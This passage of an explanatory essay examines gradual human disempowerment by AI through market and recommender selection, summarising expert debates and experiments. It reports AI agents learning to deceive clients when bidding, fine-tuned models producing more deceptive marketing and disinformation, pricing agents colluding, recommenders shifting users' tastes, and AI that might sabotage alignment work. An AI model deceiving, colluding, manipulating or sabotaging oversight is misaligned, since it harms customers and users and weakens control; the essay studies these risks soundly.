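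They also disagreed about how fast selection works. Serving people takes resources, but Christiano thinks the amount is too small to matter for a very long time. He estimated that if the average participant in an economy reinvests 99% of their income and one person reinvests only 95%, that person's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same rate of return, the share falls by only about 31%, because it is multiplied by $10{,}000^{0.95/0.99-1} \approx 0.69$.

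The result depends heavily on how much people need to spend. By the same formula, someone who reinvests half their income keeps only about 1% of their original share. Christiano expects the necessary spending to be low, since keeping people safe and comfortable should take only a small part of such a large economy. He adds that taxes typically move far more than this from savers to spenders.

Critch accepted that preserving human values is only a tiny disadvantage in the long run, but thought that ignoring them could bring a large advantage early on. He imagined two countries that both want to preserve those values. In one, a business culture focused only on efficiency spreads too gradually to alarm anyone. That country pulls ahead, and the other copies it. The groups that adopted this culture in both countries then cooperate better than the countries do, because they share one simple goal.

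Christiano doubted the last step. He argued that an American manufacturer that gives its methods to Chinese rivals will do worse than one that sells them, so selection should remove firms that give theirs away. Critch answered that two monopolies could still agree to charge each other less if both gained, and the discussion ended without agreement. Christiano seems right that a shared goal doesn't make rivals cooperate. But Critch's story may not require cooperation, since the second country could copy the first to keep up.

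Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that governments would step in. A handful of them control most of the world's wealth and weapons. They have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. As long as their own AI did not lie to them about an approaching catastrophe, they would have the means and the motive to stop it. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that two or more societies would gradually give up control of their technology until humans died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

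### Davidson on owners, buyers and leaders

Tom Davidson made a similar case against Kulveit and colleagues' argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), starting with the economy. People may stop earning wages, but some will still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among cheap copies should push the wages down towards the cost of running the systems, leaving them little to save. Governments could also tax whatever they earned.

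In the comments, a critic objected that the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, since competition should eliminate their profits too. In practice, some companies earn more than their costs and turn the surplus into a lasting advantage. Another reply was that people who live on capital are more vulnerable than people who work, because a pensioner who loses a pension might starve, while someone who loses their savings but can still earn a wage will not.

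Owners can also miss out on new wealth without anyone robbing them. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, cited the English aristocracy in an interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Davidson would presumably answer that AI can invest on its owners' behalf, as venture capitalists do today. A commenter pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Davidson replied that such limits would concentrate wealth among the humans allowed to invest, and would not favour AI.

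On culture, Davidson accepts that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but expects human buyers to keep shaping it. He predicts that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who flourish. Such copying is a form of prestige bias, which can also spread a successful person's bad habits. Kulveit objects that culture largely determines what buyers want. He gives the example of Elon Musk, whose thinking he says is influenced by anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no economic power. Davidson answers that humans will own the AI systems that produce culture, but that may not help much if the owners are companies competing to make the most clickable content.

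On the state, Davidson argues that few people would have to coordinate. He counts perhaps dozens who control the leading countries and AI companies, and asks why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost power. Kulveit thinks this misunderstands institutions, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they direct it. If a government's AI is aligned to the state as a whole, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer make. If it is aligned to the president personally, the result is a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asks why officials who saw this coming wouldn't change the AI's goals.

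Davidson guesses that a scenario where the technical problem of alignment is solved but all humans are still disempowered is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He offers no calculation, and describes the post as rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper. The estimate is most useful as a summary of where he thinks the argument is weak.

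Power could become extremely concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. Davidson grants that owners could keep their power simply by letting markets run while everyone else lost their wages and then their influence. Selection would then have disempowered most people, but humans would not have fully lost control, because the owners could still change how the systems behaved. Spreading ownership more widely would help in that case, but it would do little if competition prevented any owner from changing course.

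### Davidson's best case for the other side

Davidson also tried to construct the strongest version of the argument he was criticising. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. The AI systems do not seek power, but they give their users very little value and put more than 99% of the resources into worthless projects of their own. People use them anyway, because those who refuse fall behind.

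People then adopt beliefs that excuse their actions, for instance that an AI is entitled to its own projects. They prefer assistants that play down the danger, and they take warnings as attacks on their status. Leaders fail to agree on a remedy because there are hundreds of them and they cannot trust each other's AI. To verify another country's system, an AI would have to inspect all of that system's code and training data. The other country won't allow this because nobody has verified the inspecting AI.

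Davidson found this scenario coherent, though it still depends on misaligned AI. He then tried removing the misalignment and found the result more convincing than he had expected. In this version, companies know how to build truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer flattery and truthful systems make the companies look bad. Nobody warns the public because nobody has an AI that would. This is close to a pure case of selection, since customers' choices leave society ignorant, though society never chose that. Davidson still doubts that the threat is large, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, that truthfulness may well carry over to other questions, and the companies' own employees would want honest systems.

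He also questions whether moderate misalignment in AI would last. The AI's owners could assign millions of AI researchers to fix it. If those researchers were aligned enough to make some progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

### Advisers who would warn people in time

Davidson's confidence in leaders depends on leaders having truthful AI advisers. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, developed this argument in comments on Kulveit and colleagues' paper and on a later essay by Kulveit. Before people changed how their company or government worked, they could ask an AI whether the change would leave them powerless, and if so they would choose something else. They would not need public spirit or a treaty, because shareholders and politicians already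 want to keep their own power. They also would not have to fall behind, because an aligned AI could copy any strategy that a purely power-seeking AI would use and still let people decide how to spend the gains.

One critic answered with a simple model in which two teams of humans and AI compete, and whichever has more power at the end of a week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The critic predicted that team A would survive but its humans would no longer be in power.

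Greenblatt changed the model so that team B could start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely. If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power as effectively as A's, and B wins almost half the time. If alignment is unsolved, B might pause for a month to work on it, with a 50% chance of success. After the pause, B is still ahead only if it started more than a month ahead, a 2/6 chance. Team B therefore wins with its humans in charge in one case in six (2/6 × 1/2).

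Greenblatt thinks that pause is a one-time delay, and blames the poor odds on unsolved alignment and on team A's indifference to keeping control. The critic expects such delays to recur, because people will always be able to go faster by doing less to make sure a system is safe. A team that had to survive the same race twice would have only a 1 in 36 chance of succeeding.

A warning also has to change what people do. One reply to Davidson pointed out that political leaders regularly appoint and listen to bad advisers. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, calls this pattern "conservation of wisdom", meaning that an AI that follows the preferences of unwise people will not make them wiser. An obedient assistant may leave a cherished belief alone if its user prefers not to question it. Kulveit imagined an assistant that agrees its user is losing power and says that the government needs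 massive reform, but refuses to help because destabilising the government is against the law.

The advice itself might be poor. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that systems that care only about being scored well will make an effort only where people can easily verify the results. Such systems would be of little use for crucial problems of safety and strategy. They would give bad advice on whether a new way of running a government will leave people powerless in thirty years, because nobody can easily verify the answer. Greenblatt's argument assumes that developers have solved this problem, which is a version of the one Christiano described in 2019.

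### Passing the problem elsewhere

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that people often respond to the argument by moving the problem out of sight. When he raises the loss of jobs, they say governments will tax AI and share the money. When he asks why governments would go on serving people they no longer need, they say everyone will have an AI assistant to represent them. Others leave the problem to future AI. He also describes a "flinch", in which people follow the argument for a while and then turn to a more comfortable subject.

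The complaint is fair when someone defends each part of society by relying on another part that is also in doubt, but people's tendency to avoid an argument isn't evidence that it is correct. Davidson asked why the economy, culture and the state, if they start out serving people fairly well, wouldn't keep each other doing so. To answer this, Kulveit and colleagues need a reason why trouble would spread between these systems more easily than correction does. Their best candidate is that AI would replace people in all three at about the same time.

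### The cruxes

Much of the dispute depends on how strong selection is. Davidson asks for concrete cases in which companies or states would have a strong incentive to do something harmful, such as ceasing to produce food, and for an estimate of how strong that incentive would be. People could afford caution through a 10,000-fold expansion of the economy if it costs about as much as in Christiano's savings example. But if a cautious company loses most of its customers within a year, as Critch's boards fear, few such companies will be left by the time governments respond.

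The two sides also differ on whether people could reverse the process once they noticed it. Davidson thinks a gradual danger gives people time to understand it and respond better than they could today. Christiano rejects Critch's account of the cause but is less hopeful than Davidson about late corrections. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion employees. By then they would have no other way to get the work done, the system could stop them, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI workers, would oppose a reversal.

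The remaining disagreement is over whether ownership and demand would still give people real influence. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects them in his name, but he no longer controls them. A commenter replied that kings did not lose their powers quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. If human owners are in a similar position, they may lose control only if someone or something wants to overpower them and succeeds. Kulveit instead expects owners to keep their titles and income but have less and less say in how anyone uses the money.

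## Markets as selectors of AI behaviour

Owners would lose their say in the way Kulveit expects only if competition shaped companies and their AI systems even where the owners wanted something else. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, explained how a market could do this. Profitable firms survive while those that lose money disappear, whatever their managers were trying to do.

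In one of Alchian's examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an observer might credit them with good planning. If the fuel moves to another road, the traffic moves too, even though no driver has changed course.

A second example is closer to the worry about AI. Suppose wages rise, and every employer says they have not adjusted their workforce. Firms that already used more machinery and fewer workers now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average firm employs fewer people for each machine. By the same reasoning, an industry could automate even if no firm decided to, as long as some firms were more automated than others at the start.

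Economists often use Alchian's argument to justify treating firms as if they maximised profit, and Manne and Zywicki (2014) read him in roughly this way in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*. Alchian made the weaker claim that a firm needs only some profit, which it gets by doing better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. A costly human check on an AI system can therefore last for years if every rival has one too, but once one firm drops it, the firms that keep it are at a disadvantage.

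Alchian also warned against reading too much into survival. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stopped when its players were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, purely by luck. An AI system may likewise outlast its rivals by luck, so anyone who says that a market selected some trait should compare the result with what would have happened without selection.

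### A market of prompts

Pilgrim and colleagues made that comparison in their simulated market, where bankrupt agents' prompts were replaced with reworded copies of profitable agents' prompts. Every agent used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also wrote the new prompts. Its instructions were to rewrite an existing prompt "with variation" and did not mention a market.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. An agent that was right a fraction $a$ of the time earned $100-500(1-a)$ per round on average, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other market, wrong answers were free, but each token of output cost 1 unit, so an agent had to use fewer than 100 tokens per answer to make a profit. At the start, agents were right 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens. At that rate,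 the average agent in either market would go bankrupt in about five rounds.

After 25 rounds, accuracy was 94% in the market with fines and 10% in the other. Agents in the second market still used 160 tokens on average, so they were losing about 60 units a round, and accuracy there might have fallen further in a longer run. The agents had no control over this because they did not know the rules.

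In their control condition, which they call neutral, Pilgrim and colleagues made no payments and replaced two agents a round at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. If that rise was not just chance, rewording would explain it, and selection would account for only 27 of the 57 percentage points gained in the market with fines. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell by 27 points, but selection alone would have lowered it by 57, because rewording would have been raising it at the same time.

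The neutral condition is a better match for the market that charged for tokens, because both replaced about two agents a round. The market with fines replaced only 0.74 a round, so rewording had fewer chances to have an effect there. In both markets, final accuracy differed from the neutral level by more than chance would easily explain. The only change that Pilgrim and colleagues could not attribute to selection was a rise in token use in the market with fines.

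The agents' ancestry also points to selection. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all twenty final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral condition, where an average of between six and seven founders still had descendants. The surviving prompts from the market that charged for tokens include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those from the market with fines contain instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations.

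### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in a market that neither rewarded nor penalised it directly, because the model does long multiplication better when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, because they share a cause and so change together under selection.

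The Price equation shows how this works. Let $x$ be an agent's token use and $z$ its accuracy, and suppose that each extra token lowers fitness by $b$, so that $w = a - bx$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = -b\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)$$

If agents that write more are also more accurate, the right-hand side is negative, so selection lowers accuracy even though the fitness formula doesn't include it.

The correlation was nearly as strong (0.78) in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model, and similar selection could have different results with another model. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which AI agents played a game about giving. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. These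 agents knew the rules and could plan. The experiment also had no neutral condition, so biased rewriting may explain part of the difference.

Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately used a correlation that researchers already knew about. Once a buyer knows that short answers tend to be wrong, they can start fining errors. Unknown correlations are more dangerous and can be surprising. For example, training a model to write insecure code has made it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest another correlation, that useful AI is harder to control. Researchers could test this in a similar market by paying agents to finish quickly and counting how often the survivors still stopped to ask permission.

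Arithmetic is a poor stand-in for most commercial work. Customers can check a sum with a calculator, and few would go on paying for answers that are wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that bad agents are less likely to succeed where somebody verifies the work, but are more concerned about work that nobody can or does verify. They also used only one model and adjusted some settings in a pilot. Although their experiment meets the first of the three tests, it gives little idea of how often real markets would meet it.

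### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied tasks where customers find it harder to check what they are told. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from biographies of political candidates, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different personas, who each commented on both versions and chose one.

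El and Zou then trained the model to imitate both the version that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning the model had written before it. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Finally, they had the trained models compete against the originals and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content.

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests, where 50% would be a tie. Both figures are for Llama but come from different training methods. The summary's election figures combine a gain in votes by Llama with a rise in disinformation by Qwen. The table below matches each change in harmful content with the contests won by the same model after the same training.

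| Setting | Model and training | Contests won | Type of content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen, imitation only | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Qwen, imitation only | 52.4% | Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 30.01% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
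| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The sales result is much less striking in this form, since misrepresentation rose by about three pitches in a thousand. El and Zou ran the checker three times, and in two of those runs it flagged exactly 2.54% of pitches both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other run. A second set of experiments provides better evidence. It described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography. In these experiments, text feedback raised Llama's misrepresentation from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every run after training showed a higher rate than every run before it.

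Other harms depended on the model or the audience. With the first audience, disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts but fell in Llama's. With the second, election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The gain in persuasiveness seems to carry over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

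El and Zou tested a different claim from Pilgrim and colleagues. They trained the models to win approval, so this was directed optimisation. No sellers went bankrupt or copied more successful rivals. The models planned nothing beyond the message they were writing, though a model together with training that responds to its audience would count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. Even so, nobody intended the deception, and the models had instructions to stay truthful.

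For the same thing to happen through selection, sellers who train their models this way would have to displace those who don't. A small advantage might be enough. In an invented example, two sellers start at the same size, and each year the ratio of their sizes is multiplied by the ratio of contests won, 55.9 to 44.1. After ten years, one is nearly eleven times as large as the other. Customers who felt cheated could prevent this by going elsewhere, but the simulated customers had no chance to do so because they never received the products.

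### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment whose participants had much more agency. In each of 50 scenarios, two AI bidders competed for a contract. Each bidder knew its own true abilities, costs and schedule, but the client knew only what the bidders told it. An auditor with access to everything then counted the false claims. After a session, a bidder could review what had happened, work out how to do better and rewrite its own instructions.

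When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5 won 6% of contracts before rewriting and 48% after. The share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%. Qwen's win rate rose from 8% to 44%, and its share of deceptive turns from 52% to 68%.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which means that once most of a population uses it, a rare alternative can't displace it. Their experiment can't show this, because it had no population and each bidder rewrote its instructions only once. Competition did not create the deception either. Before any rewriting, every model made at least one false claim in at least 84% of sessions where bidders submitted a single proposal.

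It is also unclear how much their deception helped them win. Bidders that reflected with the goal of being truthful improved a great deal too, and Gemini won every contract that way, though it still deceived in about 40% of its turns and made more than five false claims per session. Stronger evidence that deception helps comes from testing the rewritten instructions in nine new scenarios. Qwen won all nine with instructions that encouraged deception and 67% of them with instructions that encouraged honesty. Bidders that had not rewritten their instructions won 11% to 22%.

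The bidders' reflections show that much of the lying was deliberate, and Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of its turns. Ying and colleagues therefore showed that agents can learn that lying benefits them when the client can't check their claims and reputation hardly matters. Selection could spread instructions to lie if companies copied them from successful bidders, perhaps without reading them closely, but the experiment did not include this copying.

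### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

AI sellers can also harm customers by competing too little. Researchers have studied this possibility since about 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). They call it autonomous algorithmic collusion, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) defines as algorithms producing prices above the competitive level even though no human designed them to collude.

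The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Its sellers used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the profit each price will eventually bring in each situation. The sellers could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others punished it with temporary cuts of their own, then gradually raised prices again. This also happened with more sellers and with sellers whose costs differed.

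A Q-learning program doesn't model its rival as a competitor with plans, so it can't conspire in the ordinary sense. But it changes its behaviour to earn more, so it has more agency than Pilgrim and colleagues' agents, though less than a bidder that reflects on its lies. High prices are a by-product of each seller's learning, not of selection among sellers.

Many other learning methods do not keep prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. They paired seven standard learning methods in all 28 possible ways, including each method against itself. After ten million rounds, 25 of the pairings had settled near the competitive price.

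Language-model agents that saw the full price history and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that received a summary and updated their pricing plan only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. Bichler and colleagues also found that language models earned more than standard methods that were still learning, which gives sellers a reason to adopt language models.

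Selection might then favour the second set-up, because it calls the language model less often and so costs less to run. Its lower prices would be a correlated trait that nobody aimed at, though in this case a welcome one for customers. But if high prices bring in more than the extra calls cost, selection could favour the first set-up. Bichler and colleagues did not simulate sellers copying each other, so their results do not show which set-up would spread. They did find that both sellers' prices could stay above cost when the sellers used different set-ups.

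High prices alone do not show that sellers are enforcing them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for enforcement by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's response with the rival's behaviour in the original market. Q-learning sellers answered with cuts 1.3 times as large, and the seller that cut first lost money. But when Tran and Yu prompted nine language models to set prices, without training them, only one punished price cuts. Others charged high prices because they misjudged the market. One small model set its price so far above the monopoly level that it earned only 13% of the competitive profit.

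What that small model learned depended on its opponent in training. Against copies of itself, it learned to charge a fixed markup close to the competitive one, whatever its rival charged. Against a seller that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but never to punish undercutting. Against a seller that kept undercutting it, it learned to match the cuts, and in four of nine training runs this was enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Models trained against the copying seller and models trained against the undercutting seller could earn the same high profits when they faced copies of themselves, so a regulator who looked only at prices and profits could not tell them apart.

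If sellers charge high prices but never respond when a rival cuts its price, a newcomer can undercut them and take their customers, so competition should eventually remove them. Sellers that punish price cuts are harder to displace. Competition might therefore remove high prices that arise by accident and leave those that sellers enforce, though Tran and Yu did not test this.

Sellers can also coordinate by sharing advice. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), a language model studied the records of simulated markets and used them to improve the pricing advice shared by two competing agents. After three rounds of revision, prices were steadier and the two sellers split the profit more evenly, but total profit hardly changed. As in El and Zou's work, an optimiser pursued a goal, but here it could read the sellers' notes as well as their results.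 Real sellers might be in a similar position if they all bought advice from the same supplier.

Collusion is the opposite of the failure in the production web, where rivals compete too hard. Agreements among competitors could reduce excessive competition but would make collusion worse.

### Changing the rules from outside

These experiments all took place in simulated markets that the researchers could stop at any time, so they provide little evidence about whether people could reverse the same process in a real economy. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, the population would probably recover if someone began to fine wrong answers. Most runs with a charge for tokens lost all but one founding lineage, and in biology lost variation can take a long time to return. But the rewriting model adds new variation with every copy, and accuracy tended to rise by itself in the neutral condition. Recovery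 might be much slower in a real company that had dismissed the people who used to check its answers.

When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media, and OpenAI could not block training on Qwen and Llama, which anyone can download and train. A developer can stop this kind of training only on models that it still hosts.

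The third test, whether a process covers all of society, is harder to study. In each experiment the researchers fixed the market's rules, and no participant could change them, however rich it became. In the production web, by contrast, countries relax their rules to attract companies. Researchers could begin to explore this with a simulated market in which successful agents can spend their earnings on changing the payment rule, while people outside the market try to change it back.

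## Recommender systems as selectors of content

Social media feeds let researchers study selection among real people, on a larger scale than any simulated market allows. In 2023, Twitter said it had to cut roughly 500 million new posts a day down to a handful for each user. The company, now called X, has since published much of the code that selects these posts, including the weights it gives different reactions.

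### How a ranking works

To build its "For you" feed, X first retrieves candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform, according to *X algorithm*, xAI's own description of the code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a 2026 analysis of the code, counts a few thousand candidates for 35 places.

A model then predicts how likely the user is to like each candidate, reply to it, share it and so on. Platforms train such models on records of past behaviour, and only to predict accurately, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022). Finally, the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

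$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a\,p_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the predicted probability that this user will take action $a$ on this post, and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives that action. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top, after adjustments that include a bonus for new authors and a check against monotony.

X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, according to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), whose title means "Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like". A like has a weight of 0.5, so a copied link has one of 20. A reply has a weight of 5, and each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004. The table applies these weights to two posts with invented predictions.

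| Action | Weight | Patient explanation | Provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 4% |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Score | | 0.175 | 0.320 |

The provocation scores much higher, although fewer than half as many users would like it. The formula has no term for what either post says, and a reply counts the same whether it thanks or insults the author. X subtracts points for predicted negative reactions, such as blocking the author, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) describes both positive and negative weights in the version released in January. But this penalty doesn't apply to a post that starts arguments without getting its author blocked.

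### Choosing posts, changing creators, changing users

The simplest way for a platform to raise engagement is to change which existing posts it shows. Users can then start seeing angrier posts overnight.

Posts change only when creators adapt. Two weeks after X published its weights, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, explained to musicians and marketers how directly uploaded video, reply chains and link penalties affect promotion there. A band that acts on this might post a clip instead of a link to its website and add a question for fans to answer. A second band may see the clip do well and copy the style without having heard of the weights. Both bands make this kind of post more common, though only the first planned around the weights. X's engineers don't need any opinion about how bands should promote themselves for this to happen. Creators can also have a language model adapt their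 posts, much as El and Zou did with a simulated audience.

Houghton's article shows that creators get this kind of advice, but not how many follow it or how much their posts change. William Brady and colleagues think that a system built to hold attention will favour posts that are prestigious, moral, emotional or about the reader's own group. Such a system would exploit the biases that guide whom and what people copy, and give them a distorted picture of what others think and feel. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) set out to test this argument in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

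A platform can also raise engagement without improving its recommendations, by making its users easier to predict or please. It could change the users it has, for instance by nudging them towards extreme views, or drive away those who are harder to predict or please. Changing users' preferences is the most worrying possibility for human control, because people rely on those preferences to object to a feed.

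### When a recommender gains an incentive to change its users

A recommender that learns only from a user's next click has little incentive to change that user, because the benefit would come later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked what could undo this protection. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learning method doesn't find a behaviour that would improve performance.

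In one of their tests, Krueger and colleagues had a program play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point now but gains it one extra point in the next round. Always cooperating therefore scores better over many rounds, but a program that counts only the current round should always defect. The researchers wanted the program to defect, because defecting stood for a recommender that doesn't try to change its users. Simple short-sighted learners almost always defected.

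They then added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn side by side. At intervals, copies of the best fifth, with small random changes to their settings, replace the worst fifth. Now the programs often cooperated, even though each one still learned only from the current round. Programs that happened to cooperate had better scores when the copies were compared, so more copies of them remained. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more likely.

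This is literally selection, and it produced far-sighted behaviour from learners with no foresight. Companies do something similar when they test several ranking algorithms on different groups of users and keep the one that retains users best. If one version slowly makes its group easier to please, it will look like the better product, and the company may adopt it without any engineer knowing why it did better. This can happen only if the test lasts long enough for the users to change and for that change to affect the results.

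Even without a population, short-sightedness did not give complete protection. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, the method that Calvano and colleagues' sellers used, set to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs it still cooperated most of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it was usually also collecting the reward for having cooperated before. It wrongly credited that reward to its current move.

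Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing a user a topic always increased their interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, and also made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Some drift was built into the simulation, so the relevant result is the increase from population-based training. That increase appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Less accurate ones caused less drift with population-based training than without it, at the same accuracy.

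Training a recommender on long-term engagement creates the incentive more directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared such a system with a short-horizon one, again on simulated users. They represented each user's taste as a point on a circle. All users started near the same point, but those whose tastes moved to certain other points would choose less randomly, which made them easier to engage.

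The long-horizon recommender moved users' tastes strongly towards one spot. It scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for the short-horizon one. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same content by the tastes users had at the start, the long-horizon recommender scored −0.08 and the short-horizon one 1.99. Users of the long-horizon recommender engaged more, but with content that was, on average, worthless by their initial tastes.

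The short-horizon recommender had no incentive to change users' tastes, but it still shifted them in the same direction, by a much smaller amount. These simulated users adjust their tastes to what they expect to see, so any recommender that shows a biased selection will change their tastes.

Carroll and colleagues chose their setting so that the incentive would have an effect, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation happens in practice. X's published score is closer to their short-horizon system, because it adds up predicted reactions to a single post. But Carroll and colleagues also note that recommender systems increasingly use reinforcement learning to raise long-term engagement, and that YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are among the leaders.

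### What rankings do to real feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

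The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much tweets ordinarily differ). Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75 SD. The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD, and users felt worse about those opponents after reading, by 0.17 SD.

Users valued the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD) but valued the ranked political tweets less (0.18 SD). The ranking seems to have selected tweets that people were glad to see, except on politics, where it selected tweets that they reacted to but did not want. These results may not generalize, because the users were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall, and rating twenty tweets in a row is not much like scrolling.

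Ziv Epstein and colleagues later found a similar mismatch with users' basic values. They surveyed 715 X users on 19 such values, including humility and hedonism, and compared their two feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For you" feed than posts that agreed with them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

Neither study shows that a ranking has a lasting effect on users. Milli and colleagues asked users how they felt just after reading each tweet, and those feelings may fade within hours.

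### Whether switching the algorithm off undoes its effects

In the best-known experiments on lasting effects, conducted during the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a considerably different mix of political content, but Guess and colleagues detected no change in their political attitudes or in polarization.

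In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested switches in both directions between X's ranked feed and its chronological one. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the two. The researchers assigned people at random to one feed or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Of the 4,965 active American users who finished the study, 1,206 had used the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the ranked one.

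The table shows how each switch changed people's answers, compared with similar people who did not switch. For attitudes, positive numbers mean more conservative answers.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (uncertain) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD (uncertain) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (uncertain) |
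| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | no effect | no effect |

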